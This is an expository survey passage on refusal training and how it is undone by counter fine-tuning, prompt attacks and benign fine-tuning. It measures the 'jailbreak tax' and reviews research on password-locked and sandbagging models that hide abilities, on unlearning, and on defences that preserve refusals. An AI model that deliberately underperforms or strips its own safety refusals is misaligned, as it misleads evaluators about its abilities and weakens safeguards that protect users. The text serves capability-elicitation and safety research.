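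Counter fine-tuning was one of the eight attacks, but it served mainly as a control. The other seven change only the model's input text, and several produced many wrong answers. The attacks could have caused those errors, or refusal training could have already damaged the model's arithmetic. Counter fine-tuning helps distinguish these explanations by showing how accurately the model can answer once it no longer refuses.

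### One training step

Suppose that after refusal training, the model's next-token probabilities following the apple question are 0.95 for "That", the first token of the refusal, and 0.03 for "You", the first token of the ordinary answer. The other 0.02 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Counter fine-tuning makes "You" the target, which reverses the pushes that installed the refusal. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the push on each token's score as its target probability minus its current one. The score of "You" therefore rises in proportion to 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, the score of "That" falls in proportion to 0.95, and the other tokens share a downward push of 0.02.

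If each step changed the scores by exactly these amounts, the probabilities would move as follows.

| | Probability of "That" | Probability of "You" | Next push down on "That" | Next push up on "You" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| After one step | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| After two steps | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| After three steps | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

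With greedy decoding, the model would stop refusing and start answering after the second step. Real training changes the weights, not the scores directly, and usually moves the scores much less at each update, so this isn't an estimate of how many updates counter fine-tuning takes.

The correct answers don't have to begin with the same word. If half of them open with "You" and half with "Clare", the average target is 0.5 for each, but the average push down on "That" is still 0.95. *SRFT* (2025) derives why: in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that push depends only on the probability of "That", not on which answer token is the target. The effect also spreads to similar word problems, as the refusal did.

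### The rest of the answer

As with the refusal, the tokens after the opening need smaller updates. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each token in responses to 256 harmful requests, with one refusal and one compliant response per request. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that training on refusals therefore concentrates its updates on the opening. The same reasoning should apply to training on correct answers, though they didn't test mathematics.

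The later tokens, however, had measured probabilities of only around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose because a sentence can continue in many ways. If fifteen later tokens each had a probability of 0.5, they would add 10.4 nats to the loss, while "You" at 0.03 adds only 3.5. In a long worked solution, the later tokens can therefore make up most of the loss, even though each gets a smaller push than the opening.

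Much of that loss comes from wording, such as whether to write "You have" or "You now have". The loss on the tokens in the calculation is a better measure of ability. After "You have 2 + 3 =", a model that can still add should give "5" a probability close to 1, so training on that token would change little. If refusal training had destroyed the model's ability to add, the loss on "5" would be high at the start of counter fine-tuning. Measuring that loss before the first update would test the model's arithmetic without giving it a chance to relearn.

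Changes to the opening of a response also affect the refusal rate more than later changes do. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that a change at a later position affects the rate only in proportion to the probability that the model reaches that position. While "You" has a probability of 0.03, better wording after it affects only 3% of responses. This fits the evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which attributes the loss of safety refusals after further fine-tuning largely to changes in the first few tokens.

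### Does a firmer refusal last longer?

Counter fine-tuning pushes down a refusal with a probability of 0.95 more strongly than one with a probability of 0.60, so the firmer refusal may not be harder to undo. Huang and colleagues call this part of the training signal the rebound force because it comes from the model's existing probabilities. The other part, the driving force, comes from the new training examples.

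In the simplest version of their theory, where training on a prompt affects only that prompt, the refusal's contribution to the rebound force has the size

$$R = s\sum_i r_i^2$$

where s is the probability of refusing and rᵢ is the share of refusals that open with token i. If every refusal opens with "That" and s is 0.95, R is 0.95. If the refusals are spread evenly over 20 different openings, R is 0.95 × 20 × (1/20)² = 0.0475. A uniform refusal therefore rebounds much more strongly. Huang and colleagues ran safety experiments with more and less varied training data, and the results were consistent with this prediction.

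Varying the wording of a refusal may make it harder to remove by fine-tuning, but Nikolić and colleagues expected their varied refusals to be slightly easier to get around with a prompt. Nobody seems to have tested both effects on the same topic refusal.

In Huang and colleagues' formula, the refusal rate falls slowly at first even when the rebound force is strong, because both forces are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is only 0.0475 when s is 0.95. The fall speeds up as the model gets closer to an even choice, where s is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.25. Similarly, in the softmax example, the probability of "That" falls by 0.16 in the first step and by about twice as much in the second.

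### Measuring what comes back

A model that has stopped refusing may still give bad answers, so Nikolić and colleagues measure how often it answers separately from how accurate its answers are. The success rate is the share of test questions that the model answers, rightly or wrongly. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, based on the model's accuracy on only the questions it answers. If the model answers A of N questions and gets C of those right, its success rate is A/N and its accuracy when answering is C/A.

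The original 70B model solved 93.9% of the mathematics questions. Here are two invented outcomes for a refusing version of it after an attack.

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, of 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| Correct answers | 920 | 80 |
| Success rate | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 92.9% | 8.1% |
| Jailbreak tax | 1.0% | 91.4% |

Both attacks overcome the refusal on 99% of the questions, but only the first gets useful answers.

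Wrong answers of this kind can look competent. In one reworded problem from Nikolić and colleagues' tests, a worker paid in kilograms of cargo gets several raises, and the model has to work out how much more he earns than a colleague. The correct answer is 20 kilograms. After an attack, the model wrote a detailed explanation but applied some of the raises wrongly and answered 7 kilograms.

The tax can also be negative. If 950 of the 990 answers were right, accuracy would be 96.0% and the tax about −2%. This could happen because counter fine-tuning gives the model extra practice in the subject and perhaps in the required answer format.

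A tax on biology isn't directly comparable with a tax on mathematics, because guessing gets 25% of the biology questions right but almost none of the word problems. A 70B model with no biology knowledge left would lose only 68% of its original accuracy, a tax of 68%, while a model that could no longer do arithmetic would have a tax close to 100%.

### When the model answers few questions

The tax leaves out refused questions so that a weak attack isn't mistaken for one that makes answers less accurate. But this can mislead when the model still refuses most questions. Suppose an attack gets the 70B model to answer 50 of 1,000 questions, and 47 of the answers are right. Accuracy is 94%, so the tax is about zero, yet the user gets a correct answer to only 4.7% of the questions. With only 50 answers, the sampling error on that accuracy is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with less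 than 2 points for the 990 good answers in the table.

The 50 questions may also be unusually easy or hard. For example, if the test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones, the original model could get its overall score of 93.9% by solving 99% of the easy ones and 86.25% of the hard ones.

- If an attack gets answers only to easy questions and lowers accuracy on them to 94%, the tax is about zero, although the model has lost five points on those questions.
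- If an attack gets answers only to hard questions and does no damage at all, the tax is about 8%.

The remedy is to calculate the original model's accuracy on only the questions that the refusing model answered.

When a system prompt told the 70B model to refuse biology questions, one prompt-based attack got it to answer fewer than 20% of them. Nikolić and colleagues report that this attack largely preserved accuracy, but the biology result is based on fewer than 200 questions.

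The success rate should also be compared with how often the model answered before the attack. After SFT, the biology models refused about 85% of questions, so they already answered about 15%. A success rate of 15% on those models could mean that the attack had no effect.

### The results for mathematics and biology

Nikolić and colleagues tested counter fine-tuning on the two 70B models that SFT had taught to refuse, one for each topic. They plot the success rate and the loss of accuracy with 95% confidence intervals but don't give exact figures. They describe counter fine-tuning as a success and conclude that the loss of accuracy is "not necessarily inherent" in getting a refusing model to answer. This implies that the loss was small on both topics, but it's unclear whether it was, say, 1% or 5%.

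Counter fine-tuning largely preserved the accuracy of the 70B model that refused because of a system prompt, on both topics. On biology, using another language model to rewrite the prompt got answers about as often as counter fine-tuning did, but reduced accuracy far more.

The prompted model is also useful as a control, because its weights never went through refusal training. Any accuracy it lost must have come from counter fine-tuning or from the prompt. If the team used the same question-answer pairs on both kinds of model, comparing the results would give a fair estimate of the damage done by refusal training alone. However, the team describes the data only as legitimate question-answer pairs and doesn't give the number of examples or the training settings, so readers can't tell whether undoing the mathematics refusal took more or fewer updates than the 69 or so that installed it.

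Prompt-based attacks often reduced accuracy much more than fine-tuning did, and some removed up to about 90% of the model's original accuracy on mathematics. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. The loss was about as large for the 405B Llama model as for the smaller ones. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more capable models lost much less in tests at Anthropic. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting.

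### What the control rules out

After counter fine-tuning, the 70B model answered arithmetic questions well. If refusal training had destroyed its arithmetic, every method of getting answers should have produced mostly wrong ones, so the large losses of accuracy under some attacks must come mainly from the attacks. But counter fine-tuning may have retaught the model arithmetic, and grading its answers afterwards can't rule that out.

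If the model did not relearn any lost ability during counter fine-tuning, the tax measured afterwards is also an upper limit on the damage from refusal training. In the invented case with a tax of 1.0%, the model could have lost at most about 1% of its original accuracy through refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues call the ability that a model loses through refusal training the alignment tax. They argue that it must be small in their experiments, because the best attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all.

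The checks on unrelated subjects couldn't have shown that the model still knew the refused subject, because a model that had forgotten how to add could still do well on humanities questions. Testing the refused subject requires getting past the refusal.

The control is more informative when the model answers correctly. If the model had given wrong answers after counter fine-tuning, the cause could have been the refusal training, the counter fine-tuning or poor training data. To find out which, the team would have had to give the original model the same question-answer training and check whether its accuracy also fell.

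## Does the second fine-tuning recover old knowledge or teach new?

A model that answers correctly after counter fine-tuning may have kept its knowledge or learned it from the training answers, and its final accuracy would look the same either way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls the first case eliciting and the second teaching. It argues that accuracy, loss curves and sample counts don't cleanly separate the two, because performance can improve with more data in both.

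Four findings together would make a strong case for recovery:

- **Few examples are enough.** Four word problems can't teach a model arithmetic.
- **Untrained subtopics recover too.** If examples about cell division bring back answers about plant diseases, the examples can't have supplied the facts.
- **Accuracy returns to its old level and no higher.** Training that teaches has no particular reason to stop at the original model's score.
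- **A model that never had the knowledge doesn't catch up on the same data.** This control measures directly how much the data can teach.

The most important test is the control, a model that never had the knowledge, because the other findings can mislead without it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The model was released before the questions were written, so it couldn't have known the answers. Its accuracy on questions left out of the training still rose significantly, which the team attributes to spurious patterns in the questions. An experimenter who believed the model had once known about these authors would have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

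### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden abilities they could verify. They studied capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, as developers need to do when they check it for dangerous abilities. A password-locked model shows an ability only when its prompt contains a password, and otherwise answers like a much weaker model.

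For programming problems, the team fine-tuned a 7B Deepseek model on GPT-4's solutions to get a strong model. They then trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one, which gave a weak model that attempts the problems but usually fails. Finally, they trained the original Deepseek model on answers from both:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ \text{weak}(x))\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ \text{strong}(x))\}$$

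Here x is a problem and pwd is the password, which appears before and after the problem. If the locked model solves a problem when given the password, the ability must be in its weights. Its accuracy with the password is also a target for any method that tries to unlock it without the password.

The team did the same for competition mathematics, for explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and for MMLU exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. The team suggests that this is because a full worked answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

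Accuracy came close to the password level on every task except the code explanations, probably because the team used reference explanations as demonstrations for that task. The strong model had learned it by reinforcement learning, which works better there than fine-tuning on reference explanations. When the strong model generated the demonstrations, accuracy came very close to the password level on all four tasks.

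Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the models' accuracy but gave better evidence that they already had the knowledge. Models unlocked with answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up more accurate than Llama 7B, though less accurate than they were with the password. A model can't get better than its teacher by copying correct answers, so some of that accuracy probably came from what it already knew. Even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks.

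### How far the recovery spread

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained on 512 demonstrations from one part of a subject and tested the model on the rest. In competition mathematics, the model recovered fully on other branches of the subject and other levels of difficulty. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject area. Recovery also spread to other areas when each area had its own password, so it didn't depend on the locks sharing one password.

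However, demonstrations from an area that the team had never locked did little to unlock the others. Further training seems to remove the hiding behaviour mainly when the examples contradict it. Safety refusals may be more fragile, since Guo, Chen and colleagues broke them with 100 ordinary examples that contained no harmful content.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the team trained it on the 64 best attempts, repeating the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations, as long as the weak model was good enough. It worked much less well on competition mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so poor that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution to reward. When the locked model imitated random text,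 reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

When it works, reinforcement learning is better evidence of recovery than fine-tuning on demonstrations, because the model never sees a correct solution that it didn't write itself. However, the model can still improve through practice, and 32,000 graded attempts allow for a fair amount of it.

Fine-tuning might hide abilities in an unusually shallow way, so the team also locked some tiny models, with 18 million weights, during their original training. The models' task was to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning. A topic refusal is also added after the original training, so it is probably among the easier cases to undo.

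### Weak answers and open refusals

A refusing model openly declines, while a password-locked model appears to try and fail. Weak answers are harder for a tester to interpret because they look like inability, whereas a refusal shows that something other than ability may be limiting the model.

A refusal should be easier to undo than a password lock in one respect. Its first few tokens largely decide whether the model answers, so training has to change little else. A locked model's bad program can begin exactly as a good one does and go wrong twenty lines later, so unlocking the model means changing choices throughout the answer. On the other hand, password-locked models practise strong answers during the locking, in the half of the data that contains the password. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models' abilities easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones.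 The mathematics models of Nikolić and colleagues apparently saw only refusals, so they had no such practice.

Researchers can test a password-locked model with and without the password, so both scores come from the same weights. The baseline for a refusing model is instead the original model, whose weights are different. The original model's 93.9% on word problems therefore shows what the model could do before refusal training, but not what the refusing model can still do.

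Reinforcement learning would depend on how often the model fails to refuse. The 70B mathematics model refused 95.5% of questions, so 640 attempts might yield about 29 answers. If its arithmetic were intact, 27 of those would be right, which is enough to start rewarding. A model that always refused would produce no correct answers to reward, like the model that produced random text.

### Later tests of models trained to underperform

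A model is sandbagging when it conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built two sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B, both with passwords. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security puzzles. The team fine-tuned each model repeatedly on a single correct worked answer and kept the version that scored best.

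Training on one answer was more than enough to bring the models up to their password level. Cedar always ended up above that level. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the puzzles, although the password raised its score by only 13. The ability that the password unlocks can't account for the extra points. They might come from ability that the password fails to bring out, from picking the best version afterwards, or from something the model learned from the example.

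Honest models improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and a plain Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game. The opponent always plays the same moves, so a model can win every time by repeating the game it saw. A model can learn a lot from a single example if the test repeats it, which is a reason not to treat a small number of examples alone as evidence of recovered knowledge.

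Recovery spread between tasks in Cedar but not in Oak. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, whereas training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its puzzle score, even though it had the ability to solve them. So if an untrained subtopic fails to recover, the knowledge may still be present behind a narrower block. Spread doesn't prove that knowledge was hidden either, because a programming example raised the plain Llama model's reasoning score by 10 points, the same amount as a reasoning example did.

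Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities didn't return, and scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier researchers had succeeded with this method, often using training data much closer to the tests. At least in these two models, weak answers and open refusals were separate behaviours.

Two papers from August 2026 avoid the problem of reteaching by leaving the weights unchanged. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set a running model's activations along one direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between underperformance and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. They found the direction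 using grade-school science questions, and it also restored the answers to WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge. One adjusted value can't contain the answers to a science exam, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) applied the method at a single layer in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%, whether the underperformance came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. However, Le and colleagues found that each of these ways of inducing underperformance has its own direction, so a direction taken from a model that gives weak answers may have no effect on one that refuses mathematics.

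### Unlearning and filtered training data

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse a topic and isn't meant to remove what the model knows about it. Unlearning trains a finished model further to make it lose chosen information. Data filtering removes that information from the pretraining text, so the model never learns it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer (1948), its weights should be no different from what they would have been if the answer were 1949. In symbols,

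$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity gives any information about the other.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers tested it indirectly. They collected facts that a model can't work out from one another, made a model unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the untrained facts recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. As a control, they trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others that it had never seen. Its accuracy was 31.2% at best, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

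The speed of relearning is hard to interpret by itself. If a model recovers after 500 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without comparing it with models that never had the knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, leaving out the biology articles for some of them. They took a model trained on all the articles and applied RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on the chosen topic. Then they fine-tuned each model on biology text until its loss on biology matched that of a normally trained model.

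| How the model came to lack biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| No biology articles in training | 85 million tokens |
| No biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of text, about a seventh as much as the strictly filtered one, so most of its biology knowledge had survived. But that is still a lot of text, and the model may have relearned some biology from it.

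Matching the loss on all biology text is also a demanding standard, and recovery can look much faster on a multiple-choice test. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which RMU lowered a 7B model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five samples from outside the unlearned material then raised the score to 62.4%.

The difference between suppressed and absent knowledge also appears in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on data without hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The team then fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. Models trained on the biology and then suppressed with Circuit Breakers soon regained the knowledge, while the filtered models didn't improve. The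 knowledge that the suppressed models regained must already have been in them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar result for three other unlearning methods. Training on text with sentences structured like those in the forgotten material brought back more of that material than training on text about the same topic. Sentence structure carries no facts, so this also suggests that the material was still in the model.

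### The mathematics and biology experiment

Nikolić and colleagues didn't design their counter fine-tuning to distinguish recovering old knowledge from relearning it. It passes one of the four tests, with reservations, and the other three remain unresolved.

| Test | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples are enough | Number not reported | Number not reported |
| Untrained subtopics recover | Not tried | Not tried |
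| Accuracy returns to its old level and no higher | Passes, but with little room to go higher | Passes |
| A model without the knowledge doesn't catch up | Not tried | Not tried |

The evidence for the passes is a plot and a verbal description of little lost accuracy, with no mention of a gain. The original 70B model already solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems, so even a model that had learned everything afresh could hardly have done noticeably better. Biology is more informative because the original model scored 79.2%, which left 20.8 points of room for improvement. The 405B model, with nearly six times as many weights, reached only 82.8%, so a score well above that would have suggested new learning.

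Testing untrained subtopics would be fairly easy in biology. WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories, and a team could train on some categories and test on the others. They would first have to remove questions that rely on the same facts, as Deeb and Roger did. In mathematics this test is much weaker, because practice at adding prices also helps with adding apples. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover skills such as programming for the same reason. The number of examples and the control therefore matter more for mathematics.

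O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models, which already provide a control for biology. Anyone could train one on the same question-answer pairs and test it. Its score would probably improve somewhat even if it learned no biology, since always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions. That strategy can't account for 79.2%, but it could offset part of the effect of any lost knowledge on the score. A mathematics control would be harder to create, because arithmetic appears in every kind of text and filtering it out would remove much of the training data.

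Recovery is still the more likely explanation, especially in mathematics. The model learned to refuse in roughly 69 updates, and abilities hidden by fine-tuning have usually come back with very little training. But the evidence that hidden abilities come back this easily is from other models, most of which gave weak answers instead of refusing.

One check needs no further training. Before any attack, the refusing 70B models answered about 45 of the 1,000 mathematics questions and 150 of the 1,000 biology questions. If they got as many of these right as the original model did, refusal training can't have done much damage to the knowledge behind them. With 150 biology answers, the sampling error would be about 6.5 percentage points either way, small enough to rule out a large loss.

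## Can later training remove refusals by accident, and what preserves them?

Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. In one case, *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to make it a clinical assistant. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed (from 52.5% to 50.6%), so testing only its medical knowledge wouldn't have revealed the drop in refusals.

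Counter fine-tuning is meant to remove refusals, whereas this training weakens them only as a side effect. The two can overlap. For example, a bakery whose assistant refuses mathematics might fine-tune it to write friendlier letters to customers. If the assistant adds up a bill in some of the example letters, the bakery has unknowingly mixed a little counter fine-tuning into its data.

### How much the losses vary

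Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the accidental loss of refusals in Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA on 14,624 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs from each of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, leaving out safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including a control experiment, they tested 150 saved versions on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

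Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that both models fulfilled. Further passes through the data raised the share again or left it about the same. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. An unchanged model also gave different results from one test to the next when it picked tokens at random.

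Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions without "Instruct" in their names, which are base models. If they used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the increase may have come from Alpaca and Dolly teaching them to follow instructions.

In the control experiment, the team had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Afterward it fulfilled only slightly more unsafe requests than before, and far fewer than after training on the original answers. This fits how the loss works. When a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, the upward and downward changes to each token's score cancel out on average. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content in the training answers, rather than from LoRA or other mechanics of fine-tuning.

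Specialised training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical model was safer in seven of the 14 pairs. However, the makers of the medical models may have added safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the medical data.

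### The 87% result in audio models

The most striking result comes from models that accept spoken input. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful spoken requests that one of the models, Kimi-Audio, then answered in two tests.

| Harmless training data | AdvBench | SafetyBench |
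|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62% | 14.16% |
| Random quarter of the dataset | 5.38% | 12.78% |
| Random half | 2.88% | 12.46% |
| Random three quarters | 32.69% | 25.45% |
| Quarter most similar in meaning to harmful requests | 87.12% | 26.30% |

The 87.12% figure is a worst case from one model, one test and a deliberately chosen subset of the data. The same trained model answered only 26.30% of the requests in the other test. Training on a random quarter of the data barely reduced safety, and training on a random half slightly improved it. Most developers wouldn't assemble the most damaging quarter by accident, though a poison helpline or a computer security firm might come close because of the subject it deals with.

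Smaller losses of refusals were common. Training on random subsets of this dataset raised the rate of harmful answers in 15 of 18 results across the three models. The table has no error bars, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that differences of a few points may not mean much.

Roh and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training on the harmless examples least similar to harmful requests, left Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before fine-tuning in every test, but the rate for Qwen2.5-Omni still rose in 11 of 12 results. The second, a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, brought the AdvBench rate close to zero in one badly affected version of each model. The Kimi-Audio version used in this test was not the one with the 87.12% rate.

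### Does the loss spread between topics?

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can, under some conditions, also make it comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to undo a mathematics refusal is the same general kind of training, so a developer who does this should also check the model's safety refusals.

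Later training can also remove refusals on harmless subjects. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0, so guessing never scored lower than refusing and sometimes scored higher.

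After this training, Llama 3.1 8B refused none of a set of unanswerable word problems and only 1% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, although the training had covered only mathematics. When 10% of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1, Llama refused 79% of the unanswerable word problems and 70% of the unanswerable factual questions, so the protection also extended from mathematics to factual questions.

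With the mixture, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 83% to 79%. The three Qwen models lost seven to ten points, or three to four problems, on a 40-problem competition test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, regained almost none of its mathematical refusals. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

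### Mixing refusal pairs into later training

The simplest protection is to include some refusal pairs in the new training data. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with one safety example for every 100 ordinary ones. They trained three chat models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, translation and programming. The safety examples came from two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the seven tasks.

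| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

With good examples, the protection had little effect on accuracy in the new task. When that task was GSM8K, about 72 random examples from Aegis cut Llama's unsafe answers from 31.0% to 5.4%, and its mathematics score stayed at 66.2%. Accuracy on the new tasks generally changed by no more than about two points, although Mistral lost about four points on GSM8K in one case.

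Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy samples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used part of BeaverTails as a source of harmful answers, so a random draw may have included examples of complying with harmful requests. Keeping only refusals, balanced across types of harm, lowered Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, which was still worse than adding no safety data.

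Zhang and colleagues compared the model's own response with the refusal in the dataset and chose the examples where the model's internal values differed most along the line between refusing and complying. These examples were refusals of requests that the model handled badly. By the same logic, a developer who wants to keep a mathematics refusal should include questions that the model sometimes answers, rather than ones it always refuses.

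Mixing can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which task accuracy doesn't measure. In the GSM8K runs, the models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes made the models less safe again.

### Continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on successive tasks without losing the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues treated refusal as the earlier task. They first trained a Llama 2 7B base model on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 answers to harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on a new task, using several methods meant to protect the refusals.

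The most successful, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some refusal pairs together with the token scores that the model gave before the new training. If x is a stored example, z its stored scores and f(x) the current scores, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - z\rVert^2$$

where λ sets how strongly the model must keep its old scores, and the second term is an average over the stored examples. Ordinary mixing rewards only the tokens in the refusal, while DER preserves the scores of all the alternatives as well.

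A-GEM uses stored refusal examples to adjust the weight updates. Suppose a model has two weights, and the slope is (3, −2) for the task loss and (0, 1) for the refusal loss. An ordinary step to lower the task loss would raise the second weight and make refusals less probable. A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the task slope, leaving (3, 0), so the step changes only the first weight.

Three other methods do not store examples of refusals. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's final activations on the new task's prompts close to their old values. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for refusal. MagMax merges the weight changes from the two rounds of training. The table gives the unsafe answer rate after training on each of two harmless tasks, followed by the score on that task.

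| Method | GSM8K: unsafe / score | Programming: unsafe / score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without protection | 66.0% / 24.8% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

DER and A-GEM preserved nearly all the refusals with only a small loss on the new task. Alssum and colleagues report that this loss was below two points for both methods, but it was 2.8 and 2.2 points in their own GSM8K results. With 500 test questions, losses this small could be due to chance. EWC failed to preserve many refusals and reduced the model's programming score by more than half.

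The effect also depended on the new task. After ordinary SFT on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, only 6.2% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 66.0% after SFT on GSM8K. Film review labels are very short, while GSM8K answers are full explanations, so training on GSM8K may have changed how the model begins its responses much more.

When 10% of the new training data were harmful, DER kept the rate of unsafe answers between 1.7% and 5.9%. Plain mixing, the method Bianchi and colleagues used, resulted in rates of 5.8% to 7.2% and kept task scores within about a point of unprotected training. Mixing is easier to set up and gives most of the benefit, so DER is mainly worth the extra work for a provider that can't trust its customers' data.

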